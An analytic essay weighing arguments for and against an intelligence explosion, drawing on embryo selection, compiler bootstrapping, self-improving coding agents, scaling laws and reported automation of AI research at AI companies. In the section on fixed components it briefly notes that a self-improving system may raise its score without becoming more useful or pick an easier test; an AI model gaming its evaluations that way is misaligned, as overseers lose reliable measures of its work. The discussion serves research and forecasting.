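Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos and must choose which to implant. A company can read an embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a score that partly predicts IQ. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing one at random, is roughly

$$G = 15 \times e_n \times \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

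- $G$ is the gain in IQ points, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- $e_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.
- $r$ is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ. Its square is the share of the differences in IQ that the score explains.
- The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the genetic scores of brothers and sisters vary only about half as much, measured by variance, as those of unrelated people.

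| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten increases the IQ gain by only about a third, so most of any future improvement would have to come from better polygenic scores. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (*Cell*, 2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. They stressed that this is an average and that the result for any one child is very uncertain.

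Companies now sell this kind of screening. The American company Nucleus introduced embryo reports that include IQ in 2025. The formula can be used to check such companies' claims. A company that promises six points from ten embryos is in effect claiming that its score explains between 13 and 14 percent of the differences in IQ. The formula itself tends to overestimate the gain, because it assumes that all ten embryos could lead to a healthy birth and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. Scores usually predict sibling differences less well, because part of what they measure between strangers is the effect of growing up in different families. Nobody can check the result directly until enough of the children are old enough to take a reliable test.

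Whether selecting embryos by polygenic score would produce a gain in g depends on how researchers built the score. They often rely partly on data about how long people stayed in education, which also depends on health and personality. Embryo selection changes which child the parents have, without making anyone more intelligent.

### Rats and mice

Chiang also said that people can't make animals more intelligent, but breeders have made animals better at learning particular things. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon ran rats through a maze and bred two lines, one from the rats that made the fewest mistakes and one from those that made the most. After about seven generations, nearly all the "maze-bright" rats did better than nearly all the "maze-dull" ones.

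Tryon's experiment doesn't refute Chiang, because breeding rats for success in one maze mostly improved their performance in that maze, not their general intelligence. Lloyd Searle (1949) gave rats from both lines a range of other tests, including different mazes. The bright rats weren't better overall, and the dull ones did as well or better on some tests. Searle thought the lines differed in motivation and emotion, for example in how much they wanted food.

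Genetic engineering has produced broader gains in mice. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between brain cells. The altered mice remembered objects for longer, and they learned more quickly which places and sounds to fear and where a platform was hidden under water. These tasks are different enough to suggest that the mice gained more than skill at one test. But the tasks all depend heavily on memory, so the results don't show that g rose. Other researchers later found that such mice also react more strongly to lasting pain, so the change may have a drawback.

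Chiang's statement about animals is too strong, because people can make mice learn better by changing a single gene, without knowing how a mouse's brain works as a whole. But nobody has produced anything like a mouse with the abilities of a monkey, and Good's argument requires improvement to continue step after step.

### Why brains are hard to improve

No known method gives healthy adults a large and lasting gain in general intelligence, which is striking given how many people would like one. But Caplan and Chiang's argument works only if the reason is that people aren't intelligent enough to find one, and much of the difficulty seems to have other causes.

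One obstacle to raising intelligence is that nobody has direct access to the mechanism behind it. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and nobody can go into an adult's brain and change its connections one by one. Doctors do much better when they can find a single fault, as with phenylketonuria.

Experiments on people are also slow. If choosing the best of ten embryos raised a child's IQ by 3.6 points, and every generation did this, a gain of 30 points would take more than eight generations, or about two centuries. Tryon got his result in seven generations of rats, which take only a few months each. He could also decide which rats mated. Researchers can't decide which people have children together, or give children a drug that might harm their brains.

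Researchers can't copy a person, so they can't test whether a programme adds three IQ points by giving it to one of two identical children and comparing them. They have to compare groups large enough to average out the other differences between children. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs nearly 400 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gain. To test whether the gain fades, researchers then have to find the same children again several years later.

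A much more intelligent researcher might work out from existing data which genes or drugs to try, and so need fewer trials. But that researcher would still have to wait for the children to grow up, and would have no copies of them to experiment on.

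## The compiler that compiles itself

A compiler has none of the problems that make brains hard to improve. Programmers can read all its code, change any line, test the result within minutes and make as many copies as they like. Chiang uses compilers as his second precedent for an intelligence explosion because they are programs that produce other programs and are often designed to make those programs faster. A compiler can also improve itself, but only once.

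People write programs in languages such as C, which a processor can't run directly. A compiler translates this source code into machine code, the basic instructions that a processor can run. Two compilers can translate the same source code into programs that do the same job at different speeds.

Chiang's example begins with CompilerZero, a C compiler that runs slowly and produces slow programs.

1. A programmer writes the source code for a better compiler, one that produces fast programs.
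2. She translates this source code with CompilerZero and gets CompilerOne. It produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because CompilerZero produced it.
3. She gives CompilerOne its own source code and gets CompilerTwo, which produces fast programs and also runs fast.
4. She gives CompilerTwo the same source code and gets another copy of CompilerTwo.

The process stops because a compiler's output depends on the translation rules in its source code, and not on how fast it runs. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo have the same source code, so they follow the same rules. If $C(s)$ is the program that compiler $C$ produces from source code $s$, then

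$$C_1 = C_0(s), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s), \qquad C_3 = C_2(s) = C_1(s) = C_2$$

Mathematicians call $C_2$ a fixed point, meaning something that an operation leaves unchanged. Programmers use this property to find errors. The standard procedure for building GCC, a widely used C compiler, is to compile it three times and compare the second and third results. A difference between them is a sign of a bug.

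All the ideas about how to make programs fast are in the source code, which never changes. The compiler applies these ideas to itself but doesn't generate new ones. Compilers have improved enormously since programmers began using this technique in the 1960s, but Chiang points out that people made all of that progress. His example shows that full access to its own code isn't enough for a program to keep improving. It is much weaker evidence about a program that can rewrite its source code.

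### The "bootstrap fallacy"

From the beginning, AI researchers wanted programs that improve themselves. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces the idea to Turing, who suggested in 1950 writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics to study.

The results were disappointing. Hall describes programs from the following decades that learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had defined, and more general ones that "learned" only when people programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to what researchers wanted. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules for searching. Both seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Many researchers came to call the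 idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

Hall accepts that many machines failed in this way, but not that every possible machine must. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on the ones it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. This is a good counterexample to the claim that such a search must stop early, though evolution took billions of years.

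### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

They started with a simple coding agent, a language model with software that let it run commands and edit files. The process then repeated these steps 80 times:

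1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent study the record of its own test results, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and begun trying a problem several times and picking the best answer.

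Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent made changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that the agents in the full system became better at improving agents as they became better at programming, which a compiler can't do. In another version, without an archive, each change had to build on the latest agent, and one bad change made later progress harder.

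The improvements also helped with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5 percent. But the agent that had developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, not much more than the original's 20 percent.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer one would have kept producing gains. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent they compared it with, which people had designed, but not the best commercial ones. The system improved only the harness and left the language model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what the system can achieve.

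### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any solution. AlphaEvolve prompts Google's Gemini models with earlier programs and their scores, and the models suggest changes. It then runs and scores the new programs and uses promising ones in later prompts.

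AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also tried more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. Many of the solutions it only matched may be the best possible. Some of its improvements were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

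AlphaEvolve has also helped improve the model it runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which reduced the total training time by 1 percent. This feedback is real but very weak. If every new version of Gemini led to another 1 percent reduction, halving the training time would take 69 versions.

Other gains have been larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Google now regularly uses it to design AI chips. Google DeepMind chose which successes to include, so they don't show how large a typical gain is.

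People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't work on problems where someone has to run each test by hand.

### What stays fixed

Newer systems change more of themselves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both the agent that does tasks and the agent that improves it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists another, MASS, which also changes its model's weights. The updated model then helps make and evaluate the next improvement.

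| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler compiling itself | Its machine code | Its source code |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | The scoring function, the search procedure and, during a run, the models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests and the rule for choosing agents |
| MASS | The agent's workflow and the model's weights | The outer loop that runs the process |

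The reported MASS experiment had only two cycles, too few to show whether the gains would grow or shrink.

Any part of a self-improving system that stays fixed can eventually stop its progress. An agent can't improve on a perfect test score, and it may find ways to raise its score without becoming more useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies a fixed scoring method as an eventual limit, and warns that much apparent self-improvement by models is really improvement in the software around them. Letting a system change its own test would remove one limit, but the system might then choose an easier test.

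These programs weaken Chiang's analogy because they find and keep new ideas, but they don't show that the process can continue indefinitely. People still train most of the models and decide what counts as an improvement.

### Does a machine have to understand itself?

Chiang also doubts that people will understand their own minds. That would be a bad sign for machines if they had to understand themselves before they could improve themselves. He cites the IBM engineer Emerson Pugh, who said that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. Chiang's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers have sequenced its genome and mapped every connection between its 302 neurons, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Chiang suspects that we will need most of them to understand the worm.

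The number of parts isn't a good guide to whether people can understand something. The largest chips had 114 billion transistors by 2022, more than a human brain has neurons. Engineers can understand these chips because they designed them in repeating sections, and no single engineer has to think about the whole chip at once. But nobody designed the worm's nervous system or the weights in a neural network to be easy to understand, so the worm is a fair comparison for current AI, even though the chip shows that Pugh's saying isn't a general law.

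In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that a machine would have to understand its own design to start an intelligence explosion. They think a machine with every human form of intelligence would, because it could understand whatever its human designers understood. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2011, because the developers of a language model understand its architecture and how they trained it, but little of what its weights do. Even Lindsey and colleagues could explain only a little of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

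The better reply is that people improve neural networks without understanding them. During training, a program measures the network's errors, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. Developers also try different designs and training data, and keep what works. Even if Pugh is right that we will never understand our own brains, and a machine never understands its own weights, the machine could still improve them.

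The disadvantage of trial and error is that it requires many trials. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that edit their own code rely on feedback that takes little time or compute, such as running a program, while testing one change to how a language model is developed takes a full training run. The paper's method predicts which changes will help and checks only a few of them with real runs. Better understanding would reduce the number of trials in the same way, so a lack of understanding makes improvement slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

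Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that even if the machine's software proved too complicated to improve, the machine could still run on faster hardware, and its owners could copy it. Chiang doubts that speed would be enough. He imagines a machine with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. It might write almost as much code as there is in Windows XP, but would be no more likely than an average programmer to make a major breakthrough in AI. Loosemore and Goertzel could accept this, because they require a machine good enough to work in an AI laboratory.

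The ability to copy AIs is harder for Chiang to dismiss. He argues that breakthroughs come from many people building on each other's work, and that developers might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one as good as a physicist with a PhD. But they could then copy that one instead of creating thousands more to get the next. The copies would start with the same ideas and blind spots, so a thousand of them would probably achieve less than a thousand different physicists. Hall also thinks unlimited self-improvement would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and he expects this to slow any takeoff.

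### Optimising for every situation

Compilers also illustrate Chiang's argument about generality. Halide is a programming language used only for image processing. Because all its programs share this purpose, its compiler can produce code as good as an expert's or better. But the Halide compiler can't compile itself, because Halide lacks features needed to write a compiler. A general-purpose compiler can compile itself, but it has trouble matching code that experts write by hand. Chiang concludes that it is hard to optimise a system for every possible situation, and that the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes there is almost no limit to such optimisation.

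Hall describes a similar argument about learning. To learn quickly from a few examples, a system has to expect some patterns more than others, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. A strong bias speeds up learning when the expectation is right, but makes other patterns harder to learn. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as every other agent in all computable environments, which supports the same conclusion. If "general" means the best at everything, Chiang is right that no machine can be general.

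A useful machine doesn't need to be good in every environment. To improve AI systems, it has to be good at writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, but it can be terrible in environments where nobody will put it. Good's machine has to be better than people at the things people do, which are still a tiny share of all possible tasks. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument requires only a rise to about 100 or 1,000 times the human level, not infinite optimisation.

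Chiang's description of AI is also out of date. He wrote in 2021 that AI programs were designed for narrow tasks such as chess or *Jeopardy!*. Developers have since trained language models mainly to predict text, and these models can also write code, answer legal questions and solve maths problems. So optimising for one task can produce a fairly general system if the task is varied enough. Nobody yet knows how much further this can go, and the models' very uneven scores on human tests are a reason to be cautious.

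### Diminishing returns

Even if machines can improve themselves, each improvement might be harder than the last. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of chess, where computing power and algorithms improved exponentially for more than thirty years but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. Enormous increases in a machine's intelligence might likewise produce only modest increases in its ability to design machines.

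Felten suggests a simple model in which the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \log I$$

The left side is how quickly intelligence rises, and $k$ is a constant. The table compares this with two faster kinds of growth. In each row, the rate at level 10 is 1.

| Rate of improvement proportional to | At level 10 | At level 100 | At level 1,000 | Type of growth |
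|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log I$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | Slightly faster than a straight line |
| $I$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | Exponential |
| $I^2$ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity in a finite time |

Thorstad says that most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that past growth isn't strong enough evidence. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

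Apart from the falling productivity of research, Thorstad's main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If only nine-tenths of a program's running time can be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times faster. For example, AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, but this cut the training time by only 1 percent. The calculation must therefore have taken up about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

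Physical limits could also slow progress. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding and weather prediction, as it had in chess.

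The evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year against a fixed opponent, its rating grows linearly, but this ratio grows exponentially, increasing tenfold every eight years. Neither scale is obviously the right one for design ability.

Thorstad also writes that nobody has provided a plausible measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a reasonable candidate, given how much they have grown since GPT-4. But developers also greatly increased computing power and spending over that period, and people did much of the research. The time horizons therefore weaken Thorstad's claim, but they don't show that machines can sustain this growth by themselves.

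Loosemore and Goertzel answer the worry about slow experiments by arguing that companies complain about a shortage of researchers, not about the slowness of nature. If more scientists would find faster ways to do experiments, we haven't reached the physical limit yet. They also argue that electronic signals can be far faster than those between neurons, which leaves room for a large increase in speed. Both arguments are reasons to think the limits are well above the human level, but neither shows how quickly a machine could approach them.

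Diminishing returns are a more serious problem the more improvement someone predicts. Thorstad's objections are strong against predictions that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. But he accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long rise to 1,000 times the human level as an explosion of sorts. By Thorstad's figures, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years.

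## AI systems that do AI research

Researchers have made machines far more capable without becoming more intelligent themselves. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they did about as well as the benchmark allows.

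Progress of this kind is the clearest counterexample to Caplan and Chiang's argument. It would be a weak reply that a better benchmark score isn't the same as more intelligence, because their argument measures people by IQ, which is also a test score. A better reply is that people made this progress, whereas an intelligence explosion requires machines to take over the research. So it matters whether a machine trying to improve AI would face the obstacles people face in trying to improve brains, and how much of the research machines already do.

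### Chiang's missing knobs

Chiang doubted that we had many good candidates for "intelligence knobs", or ways to increase intelligence without understanding how a mind works. He discussed only faster hardware, but developers of language models have at least six others.

| What changes | In an AI system | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers train a larger model, or train it for longer | An adult's brain doesn't grow, and learning takes years |
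| Training data | Developers choose what the model learns from, and can start again with something else | Schools choose a curriculum, but nobody can repeat a childhood |
| Time to think | The model writes out more reasoning before it answers | People can also think for longer, but they get tired and forget |
| Weights | A training program adjusts all of them directly | Experience changes the brain's connections, but nobody can set them one by one |
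| Harness | Programmers add tools, notes and instructions | People use notebooks, computers and advice |
| Number of copies | Thousands of copies run at once | None |

Training compute is probably the best example of a knob, because researchers have measured what happens when they turn it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that their errors followed a simple formula:

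$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

- $L$ is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, on average.
- $N$ is the number of weights in the model.
- $D$ is the amount of text it learns from.
- $E$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- $A$ and $B$ are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

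The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so doubling both model size and the amount of text quadruples it. For a model the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, this doubling removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, meaning the error above $E$. Developers can use the formula without knowing what the individual weights do.

Good candidates for Chiang's knobs exist, but turning this one further takes rapidly increasing amounts of computing power. Halving the avoidable error takes between fifty and a hundred times as much, depending on which estimates of the constants are right. Lower error also isn't the same as more intelligence, although models that predict text better have tended to do better on most other tests.

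A model's harness and its time to think are most like what people have, since a person with a notebook and an extra hour also does better work. Its weights and the ability to copy it are least like anything people have. Developers can save a model's weights, change them, test the result, and restore the old ones if the new version is worse, while a teacher whose new method fails can't return the pupils to their earlier state.

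### Breakthroughs and civilisation

Chiang argued that a machine with an average programmer's ability wouldn't achieve a breakthrough just by running a hundred times faster. Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through breakthroughs. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, developers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A fast programmer without original ideas could do a lot of that work. Anthropic accepts that progress might then stall until someone finds a new idea, though it considers this unlikely.

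Chiang believes in recursive self-improvement, but only for civilisation as a whole. People ten thousand years ago could learn as well as we can, but they had fewer "cognitive tools". Arabic numerals make multiplication much easier than Roman numerals do, though they don't make anyone more intelligent. Calculus let Newton solve new problems, and later mathematicians used it to invent more powerful methods. In his view, innovation needs many people building on each other's work.

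Chiang's best example is DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick remained active for decades after they published its structure in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs, such as methods for sequencing it. Chiang thinks AI versions of Watson and Crick, running at a hundred times normal speed, would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

He then asks how many AIs it would take to replace such a community. For the Manhattan Project, he counts the whole population from which it could recruit, that of the United States and Europe in 1942, rather than only the scientists who worked on it. Matching the innovation of all of humanity might take nearly eight billion human-equivalent AIs.

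The weak point in this estimate is recruiting, because developers can copy the first excellent AI physicist they create. Carl, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, described the result as "average ability near maximum ability". Suppose a company creates 10,000 different AIs whose abilities follow a bell curve. The best one will typically be almost 3.9 standard deviations above the average. The company could then make 10,000 equally good copies of it, whereas a group of 10,000 people would typically include only about one person that good.

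AI systems can also contribute to civilisation without replacing it. They learn from what people have written, run on chips that people designed, and work with people who check the results. Chiang calls software one of the latest cognitive tools, and says that people use simple tools to make complex ones. A language model that helps people write the next one fits this description well. His account of civilisation is therefore compatible with rapid progress in AI, as long as people remain involved.

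### Thirty thousand copies of one researcher

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Because copies share blind spots, these agents are less useful than 30,000 different people of equal ability.

Statistics gives a way to estimate how much less, at least for questions on which researchers pool their judgements. Suppose that $n$ researchers each estimate something, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

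$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

estimates from researchers whose errors are unrelated.

| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers | 1,000 researchers | 30,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If researchers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, going from a thousand researchers to thirty thousand gains almost nothing. People's errors are correlated too, since physicists everywhere learn from similar textbooks, but the correlation is presumably higher among copies of one model. Chiang seems right that copies are a poor substitute for a community on questions of judgement, such as which research direction is most promising.

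Much of research, however, is a search in which one success is enough and researchers only have to look in different places. A thousand copies can run a thousand different experiments, and each then has a different result to work from. Developers can also give the copies different instructions, train some on other data, or mix in models from other companies. All of this provides some variety, though less than people with different lives and educations do.

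Anthropic tried a small version of this in April 2026. It gave a group of agents, all based on Claude, an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured success as

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

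The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of it in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

The comparison favours the agents, because two people work only about 80 hours in a week, a tenth as long as the agents did. Anthropic also says that the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models it uses in its products, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, and their common origin didn't stop them from finding something that worked. The clear score probably helped a great deal, since it quickly shows when an idea is bad, whereas biologists in 1953 had no score to guide them towards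 DNA sequencing.

### Helping people build a successor

People use "self-improving AI" both for a model that changes itself and for a model that helps people build the next one. The MASS system is the first kind because it updates its own model's weights. Nearly all the evidence from AI companies is about the second kind. For example, when Claude writes code for a training run, Anthropic uses the code to train a new model, and the Claude that wrote it does not change.

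This difference matters less for Good's argument than it may seem, because his machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to change itself. But it does have to do the designing. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. A model that does most of the work under human direction can still speed up the process, but the pace still depends partly on the people.

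### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

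The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, as Anthropic points out. Experts have already worked on real training code, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. It shows a large improvement in the part of AI research where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result.

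Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This counts lines that went into the company's shared codebase and that its records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

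The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The figure also doesn't show who decided what to build.

To test that kind of judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

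It is fairly easy to improve on a person's choice when that choice is known to have been wrong. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, the best model would do better than the researcher in roughly 40 percent of cases, which would make it a useful adviser but a worse researcher than the person.

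In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

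Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AL5 would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

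In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the models and chose what to measure. The figures are fairly consistent about where the models are strong, but they leave it very uncertain how much faster research has become.

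### Reasons for doubt

Surveys of employees are weaker evidence than they look. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Under one interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

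METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report in February. METR criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR had also found in previous research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The eightfold increase in code has a similar problem. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the increase implies about research, though some of his colleagues reject his assumptions. A simple case shows the difficulty he faced. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and each project needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, such as reading and discussion. If the code now takes no time, they can finish twice as many projects, but they also produce only twice as much code. So an eightfold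 increase must mean that they write more code per project. Perhaps they test many ideas they would once have dropped, without finding good ones much more often.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This was stronger evidence than any survey because Anthropic had good information about its own models, but outsiders could do little to check it. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release and isn't good enough to measure or forecast progress.

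### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which appeared on 5 November 2026. To produce it, METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' test scores and figures on computing power, and interviewed about fifteen staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous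 two.

This goes further than the September system card, partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times and says that a more recent card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7. He also says that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

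A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute hadn't begun to grow more quickly, which rules out the most obvious alternative. It thinks most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from using AI in research, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase. If the pace doubled, this estimate implies that it would have risen by about 20 percent without AI.

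The staff told METR that AI mostly helps them and doesn't yet make the most important contributions by itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because employees still have to wait for experiments and for each other.

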